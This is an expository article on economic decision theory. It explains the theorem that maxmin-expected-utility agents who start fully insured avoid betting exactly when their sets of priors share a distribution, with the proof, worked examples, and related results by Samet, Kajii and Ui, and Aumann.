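# Shared Beliefs and Betting with Multiple Priors: The Theorem of Billot, Chateauneuf, Gilboa and Tallon

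## Why people bet so rarely, and how multiple priors could explain it

In economic theory, a bet is a trade that makes income uncertain when it could have stayed safe. One person pays another if some event happens and collects from them if it does not. Standard theory gives each person a single probability for every event, so two people both expect to gain from betting whenever their probabilities differ. In *Sharing Beliefs*, Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2000) studied people who each take a whole set of probability distributions seriously and judge every option by the distribution in the set that is worst for it. Their main result is that such people, starting from safe incomes, have nothing to gain from betting with one another exactly when their sets share at least one distribution.

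### A disagreement of one percentage point

Standard theory here means expected utility. A state is one complete way the uncertain matter could turn out, and exactly one state occurs. A person assigns a probability to each state and a utility to consumption in it, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. These probabilities form the person's prior, the distribution held before any private information arrives. A risk-averse person's utility rises more slowly as consumption grows, so he or she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

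Suppose Ann and Bob are both risk averse, and each will consume 100 tomorrow whatever the weather. Ann puts the probability of rain at 0.60, and Bob puts it at 0.59. Bob offers Ann tickets that pay 1 if it rains, at a price of 0.595 each. Ann expects a ticket to pay 0.60 on average, so she expects to gain 0.005 per ticket. Bob expects to pay out 0.59 on average, so he also expects to gain 0.005 per ticket.

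Risk aversion does not stop them if the bet is small enough. If Ann buys t tickets, her expected utility is

0.60 × U(100 + 0.405t) + 0.40 × U(100 − 0.595t).

At t = 0 this rises at the rate (0.60 × 0.405 − 0.40 × 0.595) × U′(100) = 0.005 × U′(100), which is positive. The harm from risk grows with the square of t, so for small t it is negligible next to the gain. The same calculation works for Bob. The argument holds for any two different probabilities, since a price can be set between them. If Ann and Bob held the same probability, no price could favour both, and risk aversion would keep them from betting.

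Expected-utility maximisers either agree exactly or bet. Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in the conference version of *Sharing Beliefs*, found this "somewhat puzzling", because the world is full of events that affect nobody's resources and that people could bet on. People also often disagree. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in their survey *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, point to newspaper forecasts of growth and inflation, and to five online heart-disease calculators that gave the same 70-year-old smoker risks ranging from 25% to 53%. (Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 makes such disagreement puzzling in its own right, at least among people who start from a common prior.) They also cite betting sites and the volume of stock trading as signs of differing beliefs, so people do bet sometimes, but a theory still has to explain why they bet so much less than they disagree.

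People might bet so rarely because of transaction costs, since they have to find a partner, write down the terms and make sure the loser pays. This explains Ann and Bob's case fairly well. With logarithmic utility, each would want to trade about two tickets, and the gain to each would be worth roughly half a cent if they count in dollars. Almost any transaction cost would exceed that. But the gain grows roughly with the square of the gap in beliefs. If Ann's probability were 0.70 and Bob's 0.50, a bet at 0.60 would be worth about two dollars to each of them, four hundred times as much, and transaction costs would have to be much higher to prevent it. Billot and colleagues likewise treat transaction costs as allowing for small differences in belief. Under the single-prior model, people who don't bet on something must then have nearly the same beliefs about it. Billot and colleagues find this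 hard to believe, and instead count the rarity of bets as evidence against the model.

Another possible explanation for the absence of a bet is the fear that the other side knows something, which Morris (1997) added to the single-prior model in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*. In one of his examples, each bettor receives a private signal about the event and allows for what the other's willingness to bet reveals. No bet then takes place unless the buyer's prior odds on the event are more than four times the seller's. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.50 give odds of 7 to 3 and 1 to 1, a ratio of only about 2.3, so even the larger disagreement above would produce no trade. This fear seems a weaker explanation when both sides read the same public forecast, but an observer cannot tell which account is right from the absence of a bet alone. Billot and colleagues ask how much their kind of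 model can explain about betting, without claiming that it explains the full complexity.

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, a 1986 discussion paper, Bewley had already proposed that people keep to the status quo unless they positively prefer the alternative. Billot and colleagues note that he was motivated partly by the absence of widespread betting.

### An economy in which all risk is optional

To make the question precise, Billot and colleagues use a setting in which betting is easy to recognise. It is an exchange economy with n agents, S possible states and a single good, which we can think of as money. The agents trade before they know the state and consume afterwards. Agent i consumes C_i^j in state j, and C_i lists the agent's consumption in all S states. The agents divide a positive total w, which is the same in every state, a condition economists call no aggregate uncertainty.

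An allocation says who consumes how much in each state. It is

- feasible if the agents' consumption adds up to w in every state, so that C_1^j + … + C_n^j = w for each j;
- interior if every agent consumes a positive amount in every state;
- a full-insurance allocation if each agent consumes the same amount in every state, though different agents may consume different amounts;
- Pareto optimal if no feasible change would make someone better off and no one worse off, each judging by his or her own preferences.

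When the total endowment is the same in every state, nobody has to bear any risk. Suppose an umbrella seller earns 100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and an ice-cream seller earns 100 only if it stays dry. Each faces a lot of risk, but together they have 100 in either state, so they can hedge by agreeing to take 50 each, which removes the risk for both. If a storm could wipe out both incomes, somebody would have to bear the loss, and a contract on the weather might simply move the risk to the person who minds it less. With a constant total, if consumption still varies with the state after trade, the agents have chosen to make it vary, which is betting. If they have no motive to bet, full-insurance allocations are Pareto optimal.

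### Judging by the worst prior

The agents' preferences come from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. The paper starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the subject is not told how many there are of each. The subject can win $100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability fits this pattern, because if the subject is indifferent between the colours in urn B, each must have probability one half, which makes urn B as good as urn A.

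Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion, as distinct from the dislike of risk with known probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain it by supposing that the subject knows too little about urn B to settle on one prior, so considers a set of them and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the share of black balls ranges from 30% to 70% across the set, a bet on black has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.3, and so does a bet on red. A bet on either colour in urn A has a 0.5 chance of winning.

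Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms on choice, two of which set it apart from ordinary expected utility. The axiom of uncertainty aversion requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, letting a fair coin decide which colour to back in urn B gives a half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture works as a hedge. The other axiom, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, never change which one the person prefers. Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third option, which rules out a preference for hedging. Together with more familiar requirements such as transitivity and continuity, the axioms hold exactly when the person follows the rule with a set of priors that is closed (it includes its own boundary,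 so a worst prior exists) and convex (it includes every average of its members). The set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all options.

An observer therefore infers the set from choices, like the single prior of standard theory, and the set need not represent the evidence. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that a larger set goes with greater ambiguity aversion, so a wide range of probabilities for rain may reflect poor information, caution, or both.

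In the exchange economy each agent i has a set of priors P_i and values the consumption plan C_i at

V_i(C_i) = min over p in P_i of E_p[U_i(C_i)].

Here p is a prior that assigns a probability p^j to each state j, U_i converts consumption into utility, and E_p[U_i(C_i)] is the expected utility p^1 × U_i(C_i^1) + … + p^S × U_i(C_i^S). The minimum is the smallest value of this sum over the priors in P_i. If P_i contains only one prior, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If agent i consumes a sure amount c, every prior gives the same expected utility, U_i(c), so ambiguity makes no difference.

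Billot and colleagues assume that each U_i is differentiable, strictly increasing and strictly concave, so utility changes smoothly, every agent prefers more to less, and every agent is risk averse. They also assume full support, meaning that every prior in every P_i gives each state a strictly positive probability. An agent who gave some state zero probability would not care about gains or losses in it.

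### A ticket on rain

With two states, rain and no rain, a set of priors is just a range of probabilities for rain. Take an agent whose range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and who consumes a sure amount. A small ticket pays 1 if it rains and costs q. Under a prior that gives rain probability p, buying the ticket brings an expected gain of p − q, and selling it brings q − p. The buyer's worst case is the lowest probability in the range, and the seller's is the highest:

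- buying has a worst-case expected gain of 0.4 − q, which is positive only if q is below 0.4;
- selling has a worst-case expected gain of q − 0.6, which is positive only if q is above 0.6.

The agent neither buys nor sells at any price between these figures. Someone with the single probability 0.5 would buy below 0.5, sell above it, and stay out only at exactly 0.5. The cautious agent has no single switching price because she judges buying and selling by different priors. When buying, she worries that rain is unlikely, and when selling, she worries that it is likely.

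Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, found this range of inaction for an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. They described beliefs by a convex capacity, which gives events weights that need not add up to one. Using a convex capacity is equivalent to taking the worst case over a set of priors. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, give an example with an asset that pays 3 in a good state and 1 in a bad one. If the probability of the good state lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the expected payoff lies between 1.8 and 2.4, and a risk-neutral investor takes no position at prices between those two values. The range exists even without transaction costs, and it widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty.

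The reluctance to bet depends on where the agent starts, as Gilboa and Marinacci note in a footnote. Suppose the agent with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 already holds one small ticket on rain. Its worst-case value to her is about 0.4, so she will sell it for 0.45. She would not sell a ticket she did not own at that price, because that sale would create uncertainty, while selling her own ticket removes it. Ambiguity aversion discourages betting and encourages insurance, which is why the question about bets assumes that agents start fully insured.

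Now suppose two such agents meet, both with sure consumption. One has the range [0.4, 0.6] and the other [0.5, 0.7]. The second will buy only at a price below 0.5, but the first will sell only above 0.6. The first will buy only below 0.4, but the second will sell only above 0.7. No price is acceptable to both, even though the midpoints of their ranges are ten percentage points apart, whereas Ann and Bob could bet with single probabilities only one point apart.

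If the ranges are instead [0.6, 0.8] and [0.3, 0.5], the agents can bet. At a price of 0.55 the first agent buys, with a worst-case expected gain of 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, and the second sells, with a worst-case expected gain of 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. Both would accept any price strictly between 0.5 and 0.6, provided the stake is small enough for risk aversion not to matter. A bet requires one range to lie entirely above the other. Agents whose ranges only touch, such as [0.4, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.7], will not bet, because the price would have to be below 0.5 for the buyer and above 0.5 for the seller.

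The subtitle of Billot and colleagues' paper, "Between Agreeing and Disagreeing", refers to a "grey area" in which people do not agree, since their sets of priors differ, but also do not disagree in the sense of being willing to bet against each other. Expected-utility maximisers have no such area, because they share a prior only if they all have the same one. Agents with sets of priors share a prior if at least one distribution belongs to every set. Under this definition, the condition for no betting is the same in both models. It also holds for any number of agents and states. Nakamura (2025) restates this general result in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, where constant allocations are Pareto optimal if and only if some distribution is plausible to everyone.

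## The theorem and its proof

With two states, checking for a bet means comparing prices for a single ticket. With more states and more agents there is no single price to compare, and the result needs a different argument. Billot and colleagues prove that, in the economy with a constant total w, these four claims are equivalent:

- (i) some interior full-insurance allocation is Pareto optimal;
- (ii) all Pareto optimal allocations insure everyone fully;
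- (iii) full insurance is Pareto optimal however the agents divide the total;
- (iv) at least one distribution belongs to every agent's set of priors.

Without the word "interior", claim (i) would always be true. Suppose one agent gets the whole total w in every state and the others get nothing. Everyone is fully insured. Any change would take something from that agent in some state and make her worse off, since all her priors give that state a positive probability. The allocation is therefore Pareto optimal whatever the agents believe.

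The equivalence implies that agents who share a prior cannot improve on any full-insurance allocation, while agents who share none can improve on every one that leaves each of them something to stake. Wealth and risk aversion affect the size of the bet, but not whether one exists.

### Why a shared prior rules out betting

Suppose the agents share a prior π, and take any feasible allocation C in which agent 1's consumption varies between states. Now give each agent i the mean of his or her old plan under π, c̄_i = E_π[C_i], in every state. The old plans add up to w in each state, and the averaging uses the same π for everyone, so the means also add up to w. For every agent,

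V_i(C_i) ≤ E_π[U_i(C_i)] ≤ U_i(c̄_i) = V_i(c̄_i).

The first inequality holds because π is one of the agent's priors, so the worst-case expected utility cannot exceed the expected utility under π. The second follows from risk aversion, and the equality holds because ambiguity does not affect the value of a sure amount.

The second inequality is strict for agent 1, since U_1 is strictly concave and π gives positive probability to the states between which her consumption differs. Averaging makes her better off and nobody worse off, so C is not Pareto optimal. This proves that (iv) implies (ii).

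This step needs strict concavity because risk-neutral agents with the same single prior would be indifferent to a fair bet, so some optimal allocations would include one. It also needs full support, but only for the shared prior. Billot and colleagues credit this half of the theorem to earlier work, including a 1998 paper by Dana.

To get from (ii) to (iii), suppose some full-insurance allocation were not Pareto optimal. Among the feasible allocations that everyone likes at least as much, choose one with the highest sum of the agents' values V_i. One exists because preferences are continuous and the set of feasible allocations is closed and bounded. It is Pareto optimal and dominates the original, and by (ii) it also gives full insurance. But two full-insurance allocations divide the same sure total, so nobody can get more in one of them without someone else getting less. This contradiction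 proves (iii). Billot and colleagues instead average a second time under the shared prior. Claim (i) follows from (iii), since giving everyone w/n in every state is an interior full-insurance allocation.

### Building a bet when there is no shared prior

The new part of the theorem is that (i) implies (iv). Billot and colleagues prove it by showing that agents without a shared prior can improve on any interior full-insurance allocation through transfers, where t_i^j is the amount that agent i receives in state j, or pays if it is negative. The transfers must sum to zero across agents in every state, and each agent's expected transfer must be positive under every prior in that agent's set. The separation theorem below guarantees that such transfers exist.

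Let agent i start with the sure amount c_i and receive a small multiple ε of the transfers. Then

V_i(c_i + εt_i) = U_i(c_i) + ε × U_i′(c_i) × m_i + terms that shrink faster than ε,

where m_i is the smallest value of E_q[t_i] over the priors q in P_i. Compactness matters here. Each prior gives a positive expected transfer, but there are usually infinitely many priors, and their values could in principle come arbitrarily close to zero. Because P_i is closed and bounded, some prior attains the minimum, so m_i is itself positive. For small enough ε the gain outweighs the remaining terms, and every participant is better off. Nobody else's consumption changes. The starting allocation is interior, so everyone can afford the losses.

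This step doesn't use concavity or full support. It does require marginal utility to be positive at c_i, which the assumptions on U_i guarantee. Dana had shown that agents share a prior if the economy has a competitive equilibrium with full insurance, but Billot and colleagues note that her proof relied on concave utility and the existence of an equilibrium.

### Separating n sets at once

If two compact convex sets have no point in common, the ordinary separation theorem gives a hyperplane (a straight line in the plane) that runs strictly between them. For sets of priors, this hyperplane corresponds to a trade t whose expected value is positive under all of one agent's priors and negative under all of the other's. The two agents can then bet, with the first taking t and the second taking −t. With three or more agents this argument may fail, because each pair of sets may overlap even though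 no prior belongs to all of them.

Billot and colleagues therefore prove a version for n convex, compact, non-empty sets P_1, …, P_n. The sets have no common point exactly when there are

- a group I of agents,
- a point p in the convex hull of their sets (the smallest convex set that contains them all), and
- a linear function h_i for each agent in I,

such that the functions h_i add up to zero and h_i(q − p) is positive for every q in P_i. In geometric terms, a hyperplane passes through p for each member of the group, and that member's whole set lies on one side of it.

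One direction is immediate. If some q belonged to every set, each h_i(q − p) would be positive, yet their sum would have to be zero. For the other direction, Billot and colleagues first drop agents until the remaining group has no common prior but would have one if any single member left. If two agents remain, the ordinary theorem is enough. For a larger group, now numbered 1 to n, they argue by induction:

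1. Let A be the intersection of the first n − 1 sets. It is disjoint from P_n, so a hyperplane H separates the two.
2. Each of the first n − 1 sets contains A on one side of H and overlaps P_n on the other. Since it is convex, it must cross H. For the same reason, any n − 2 of these sets have a common point on H. All n − 1 together do not, because their common points form A, which lies off H.
3. The slices of these sets along H therefore meet the conditions of the theorem with one set fewer. This gives a point p on H and n − 1 linear functions on H that add up to zero.
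4. Each function extends to the whole space in such a way that, measured from p, it is positive on its agent's whole set. The sum of the extended functions is zero on H and positive on A's side. Minus this sum is therefore positive on the side where P_n lies, and it serves as h_n.

The transfers are then t_i^j = h_i^j − h_i(p), where h_i^j is the weight of h_i on state j. The expected transfer under a prior q is h_i(q − p), which is positive for every q in P_i. The transfers add up to zero in every state.

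Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, had independently found a similar result with a much shorter proof. He considered two sets of lists of n distributions, one distribution for each agent. The first set contains every list whose i-th entry comes from P_i, and the second contains every list that repeats a single distribution n times. The agents share a prior exactly when these sets intersect. If they don't, the ordinary separation theorem yields payments g_1, …, g_n. The sum of the agents' expected payments is positive whichever priors they pick from their sets, but the payments add up to a negative amount in every state. Samet then raised the payments until they added up to zero, which can only help the agents. He then spread the gain by adding side payments that were the same in every state and added up to zero across agents, so that every agent's lowest expected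 payment was positive.

Samet's version covers closed convex sets of distributions over finitely many states. Billot and colleagues describe it as weaker than theirs because his hyperplanes need not meet at a single point in the convex hull. They derive his result from their own and doubt that his method could be amended to give theirs. Their version also covers infinite-dimensional spaces. But with finitely many states, Samet's payments already have both properties that the transfers need, so his shorter argument would have been enough to prove the theorem about betting. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) later used the separation theorem and did not need the common point either.

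### Three agents who bet only as a group

A made-up example shows why it is not enough for every pair of agents to share a prior. There are three states and three agents, and every agent has the same sure consumption. Agent i's set of priors contains every distribution that gives state i a probability of at least 0.4 and each other state at least 0.05.

Each pair of agents shares a prior, so by the theorem no two of them will bet with each other. For example, the distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) belongs to the sets of agents 1 and 2. But no distribution belongs to all three sets, because it would have to give each state a probability of at least 0.4, and these probabilities would add up to at least 1.2.

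The three can therefore bet as a group. Each agent receives 2/3 in his or her own state and pays 1/3 in each of the other two. In every state one agent receives 2/3 and two agents pay 1/3, so the transfers add up to zero. If agent i's state has probability q^i, the expected gain is

(2/3) × q^i − (1/3) × (1 − q^i) = q^i − 1/3.

This is at least 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.067, under every prior in the agent's set. Here the point p from the separation theorem is the distribution that gives each state probability 1/3. It belongs to none of the three sets. Agent i's hyperplane consists of the distributions with q^i = 1/3.

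Risk aversion determines the stakes. Suppose each agent has logarithmic utility and starts with 100. At the size of this bet they prefer, each puts 10 into a pot, and the agent whose state occurs takes all 30. Each agent therefore consumes 120 in one state and 90 in the other two. Under the agent's worst prior, this is as good as receiving about 100.98 for certain.

An example like this requires at least three states. With two states, each set of priors is an interval, and if every pair of intervals overlaps, they all have a point in common. More generally, Helly's theorem on convex sets implies that with S states, if the agents have no prior in common, then some group of at most S of them has none in common.

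### Are such bets improvements?

All three agents prefer the bet to full insurance, so the bet is a Pareto improvement by the usual definition. Yet it produces nothing and only makes their safe incomes risky. Under any single distribution, the three expected gains sum to zero, so at most two agents can be right to expect a gain.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that a Pareto improvement is less compelling when it depends on beliefs that cannot all be correct. They compare two mathematically identical trades. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps a banana for an apple with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, two risk-neutral people each start with a dollar regardless of the price of oil, and bet it on whether oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks this has probability 2/3 and the other thinks 1/3. At least one of them must be mistaken, which cannot happen with tastes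 in fruit. A related paper, *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013), gives the example of a ring whose buyer thinks it can foretell the future. The seller thinks it can't, and would keep the ring if she agreed with the buyer.

Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they call No-Betting-Pareto dominance, for agents who each hold a single belief. A new allocation f dominates an old one g if it meets two conditions:

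- everyone whom the change affects strictly prefers f to g, each judging by his or her own belief;
- there is a single distribution p_0 under which all of them would still strictly prefer f.

Nobody has to believe p_0, so the test allows people with different beliefs to share risk. Gayer and colleagues describe an entrepreneur who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and a risk-neutral investor who gives it 30%. He invests $1 million and will gain $4.5 million if it succeeds, so his expected gain is positive at any probability of success above about 18%. She benefits from his money at any positive probability. The deal passes the test because a shared belief of, for example, 50% would justify it to both.

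By this test, nothing dominates a full-insurance allocation, whether or not the agents share a prior. Suppose a bet moves each affected agent i from a sure g_i to f_i, and each would prefer f_i under p_0. Since the agents are risk averse or risk neutral, the mean of each f_i under p_0 must be greater than g_i. The mean of their total consumption must then be greater than the sure total they started with, which is impossible because a bet adds nothing to the total in any state. This is the averaging argument from the first half of the theorem, with p_0 in place of the shared prior.

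*No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (2022) extends the test to maxmin agents by allowing a common set of priors, instead of a single belief, to justify the trade. The extension makes no difference when the agents start fully insured. If the trade is better than a sure amount in the worst case over the common set, it is better under every prior in the set, so any one of them could serve as p_0. The three-agent bet therefore fails the extended test too.

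Others would let people act on their own beliefs. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, considers two investors who know that only their beliefs differ, want to trade anyway and harm nobody else. He finds the ordinary Pareto criterion more persuasive than a rule that would stop them. He also doubts that beliefs differ in kind from tastes, since an observer cannot tell them apart from choices alone. Someone who assigns state 1 a probability of 2/3 makes the same choices as someone who assigns it 1/2 but cares twice as much about consumption in that state as in the other. A regulator would also struggle to tell a bet from a hedge.

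Gilboa and colleagues accept that one could coherently treat probabilities as merely part of preferences, but reply that people treat the two differently. People ask experts for probabilities, change their minds with new evidence and criticise each other's beliefs as unreasonable. Gilboa and colleagues also say that even someone who would let individuals bet on their own beliefs could hardly extend this to a pension fund that bets with its members' money. The pension fund seems the easiest case for their criterion, because the members have not chosen the belief the fund acts on.

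Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, identify a difficulty with the criterion. Suppose that everyone in one town gives state 1 a probability of 2/3, and a risk-neutral insurer there covers a client against state 2. The insurer receives 1 in state 1 and pays 1 in state 2. In another town everyone gives state 1 a probability of 1/3, and a second risk-neutral insurer sells the opposite cover. Crès and Tvede hold that a regulator should allow each contract, since the parties to it have the same beliefs, and should also allow the two together. But the two insurers' positions, taken on their own, amount to a bet between them. If the regulator must also allow any self-contained part of what it has allowed, it must allow that bet. Crès and Tvede prove that the only policy meeting all three requirements is to allow every trade that the parties prefer.

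No-Betting-Pareto dominance fails the requirement about combining trades. The first insurer gains on average only if the probability of state 1 is above one half, and the second only if it is below one half. Under no single belief do both gain on average, so the two contracts together fail the test, although each passes separately and the insurers never deal with each other.

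## Bets on events, private information and agreeing to disagree

The transfers in the theorem can take a different value in every state, whereas an ordinary bet, such as a ticket on rain, has only two payoffs. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Agreeable Bets with Multiple Priors*, show that two people with sets of priors may have no prior in common even when there is no event for which they can agree on a ticket price.

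### A trade that no ticket can replace

Kajii and Ui set aside risk aversion and study two agents who judge a trade by its worst-case expected gain. As with the ticket on rain, the agents can bet on an event exactly when one agent's lowest probability for it exceeds the other's highest.

With single priors, two agents who cannot bet on any event must have the same prior, so they have no reason to trade at all. With sets of priors, two agents may be unable to bet on any event and still have a reason to trade. Kajii and Ui give an example with three states, in which agent 1's set of priors is the line segment from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and agent 2 has the single prior (0.3, 0.25, 0.45).

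| Event | Agent 1's range | Agent 2's probability |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 |
| State 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.25 |
| State 3 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.45 |

Agent 2's probability always lies inside agent 1's range. A bet on two of the states is a bet against the third, so the table covers every bet on an event. No such bet is acceptable to both agents. But they don't share a prior, because all of agent 1's priors make states 1 and 2 equally likely and agent 2's does not.

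They can therefore trade. Suppose agent 1 receives the transfers (−0.975, 1.025, 0.025) from agent 2. Agent 1 is then betting at even odds on state 2 against state 1, with the bet called off in state 3, and also receives 0.025 in every state. Agent 1 expects to break even on the bet under every prior, and agent 2 expects to win 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 on it, so after the payment each expects to gain 0.025.

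The gap between trades and bets closes if each agent's set of priors is the core of a convex capacity. A capacity v, which assigns weights to events, is convex if v(E) + v(F) ≤ v(E ∪ F) + v(E ∩ F) for all events E and F. Its core contains every distribution that gives each event at least its weight, so minimum probabilities for events describe the core completely. Agent 1's set in the example is not a core, because no list of minimum probabilities can express the belief that states 1 and 2 are equally likely. Agent 1's minimum probabilities are 0.2 for each state, 0.4 for states 1 and 2 together, and 0.6 for state 3 together with either of the others. Agent 2's prior meets all these minimums, so the agents would share a prior if agent 1's set contained every distribution that meets them.

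To prove the general result, suppose the two sets are the cores of convex capacities v_1 and v_2, and the agents cannot bet on any event. Then agent 1's lowest probability for each event E is no greater than agent 2's highest, which means that v_1(E) ≤ 1 − v_2(not E). By a theorem of Frank from 1982, some distribution q fits between these bounds for all events at once:

v_1(E) ≤ q(E) ≤ 1 − v_2(not E).

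The left-hand inequality puts q in agent 1's core. Rearranging the right-hand inequality shows that q gives "not E" at least the weight v_2(not E), which puts q in agent 2's core. The agents therefore share the prior q, so two agents with disjoint cores can always bet on some event.

With two states, every set of priors is a core, so comparing ticket prices was enough in that case. The result holds only for two agents. In the earlier example with three agents, the sets of priors are also cores, but the agents could bet only as a group.

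### Aumann's theorem and the no-trade theorem

So far the agents have learned nothing about the state, but the best-known results on disagreement concern people with private information. In the usual model, each agent divides the states into non-overlapping groups, which we can call signals, and learns which group contains the true state. The agent then conditions the prior on that signal to get a posterior.

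Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

To prove this, let M be the smallest event that is common knowledge. M is a union of agent 1's signals, and after each of them agent 1 gives the event E the same posterior, x. The probability of E given M is an average of these posteriors, so it is also x. By the same argument, it equals agent 2's posterior, y. Since the agents have the same prior, x and y are equal.

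*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved a similar result about trade. Suppose the agents have reached a Pareto optimal allocation, and each then receives a private signal. It cannot become common knowledge that some further trade would benefit all of them. If everyone would gain from the trade after every signal, everyone would have gained from agreeing to it beforehand, so the allocation would not have been Pareto optimal.

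The theorem of Billot and colleagues does not involve signals. Billot and colleagues derive a shared prior from the absence of betting, whereas Aumann assumes a common prior and derives a conclusion about posteriors. Their agents can also know each other's sets of priors exactly and still hold different sets without wanting to bet.

### From signals to sets of priors

Mathematically the two settings are nevertheless very close, as Kajii and Ui show. Take an agent with a single prior and private signals:

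1. List the agent's posteriors, one for each possible signal.
2. Form their convex hull, which contains every average of them.
3. Consider a trade with a positive expected gain after every signal. The expected gain under an average of posteriors is the average of the expected gains, so it is positive under every distribution in the hull. Conversely, a trade with a positive expected gain under every distribution in the hull has one under each posterior.

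This agent would therefore accept a trade after every signal exactly when an uninformed maxmin agent whose set of priors is the hull would accept it. By the theorem on shared priors, there is a trade that all agents would accept after every signal exactly when their hulls have no distribution in common.

Suppose there are four states. Agent 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}, and either way considers the two remaining states equally likely. The posteriors are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and their hull contains every distribution that gives states 1 and 2 equal probability and states 3 and 4 equal probability. Agent 2 learns nothing and believes (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). This belief lies in the hull, so no trade is acceptable to both agents after every signal.

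A distribution that lies in every hull could have been a common prior, since conditioning it on an agent's signal gives that agent's posterior. But the agents need not have started from it. For example, agent 1's prior might have been (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), and the two would then have bet on {1, 2} before the signal, at any price between 0.6 and 0.9. After the signal, agent 1 knows whether a ticket on {1, 2} will pay. He would buy one at such a price only if it will, and sell one only if it won't, so there is no longer a ticket that he would buy whichever signal he receives, or sell whichever signal he receives.

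If agent 2's belief is instead (0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2), it lies outside the hull. Agent 1 gives the event {1, 3} a probability of 0.5 after either signal, and agent 2 gives it 0.55. Agent 2 can buy a ticket on {1, 3} from agent 1 at a price of 0.525, and each expects to gain 0.025 whichever signal agent 1 has received. Aumann's theorem rules out this open disagreement between agents with a common prior.

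A common prior exists exactly when there is no such trade, a result Kajii and Ui credit to Morris (1994), Samet (1998) and Feinberg (2000). Samet proved his version of the separation theorem to establish this result.

Agents without a common prior don't always have a commonly known disagreement about an event. In the three-state example, suppose agent 1 has a single prior and learns whether state 3 has occurred. If it hasn't, he considers states 1 and 2 equally likely. Agent 2 learns nothing and believes (0.3, 0.25, 0.45), as before. There is no common prior, and the transfers (−0.975, 1.025, 0.025) still give agent 1 an expected gain of 0.025 after either signal. But there is no event that one agent always considers more likely than the other does. Kajii and Ui's explanation is that the hull of an agent's posteriors is generally not the core of a convex capacity.

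When some information is public, one has to apply the test separately within each public event. Martins-da-Rocha (2010), in *Interim efficiency with MEU-preferences* (MEU stands for maxmin expected utility), considers two agents who both learn whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. They have the same posterior after {3, 4} but different ones after {1, 2}. Their hulls overlap, so no trade is acceptable after every signal, but they will trade if they learn {1, 2}.

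### Several priors and private information

An agent with several priors generally has a set of posteriors after each signal. Kajii and Ui (2007), in *Interim Efficient Allocations under Uncertainty*, call a distribution compatible with an agent's posteriors if conditioning it on each signal gives a member of the agent's posterior set for that signal. The compatible distributions again form the convex hull of all the agent's posteriors. If everyone is fully insured, there is a trade that all agents prefer after every signal exactly when no distribution is compatible with everyone's posteriors.

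Private information can end betting in this model. In one of Kajii and Ui's examples, agent 1 again learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Beforehand, agent 1 assigns states 1 and 3 a probability of exactly 1/6 each, and is sure only that states 2 and 4 each have a probability of at least 1/6. Agent 2 learns nothing and has the single prior (1/8, 3/8, 1/8, 3/8). Before the signal, they can bet on state 1 at any price between 1/8 and 1/6.

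When agent 1 learns {1, 2} and updates every prior, the probability of state 1 changes from a precise value to a range from 1/4 to 1/2, because the prior probability of state 2 could be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. State 3 has the same range after {3, 4}. Agent 2's prior gives state 1 a probability of 1/4 given {1, 2}, and state 3 a probability of 1/4 given {3, 4}. Both values lie within agent 1's ranges, so there is no longer a trade that both agents would accept after every signal.

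Kajii and Ui found a condition that rules out trade between agents who are not fully insured, but it isn't always necessary. This is because a maxmin agent who already bears some risk evaluates small trades using only the priors that are worst for their current consumption. Kajii and Ui looked for the worst distributions among all compatible priors, and these may all belong to the worst signal. But after a different signal, the agent decides whether to accept a trade using the posteriors that are worst after that signal.

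Martins-da-Rocha solved this by changing the order of the steps:

1. After each signal, keep only the posteriors that are worst for the agent's current consumption.
2. Adjust these for risk aversion by multiplying each state's probability by the marginal utility of consumption there, and rescale so that they add up to one.
3. Form the convex hull over all signals.

No trade is acceptable to everyone after every signal exactly when these hulls have a distribution in common.

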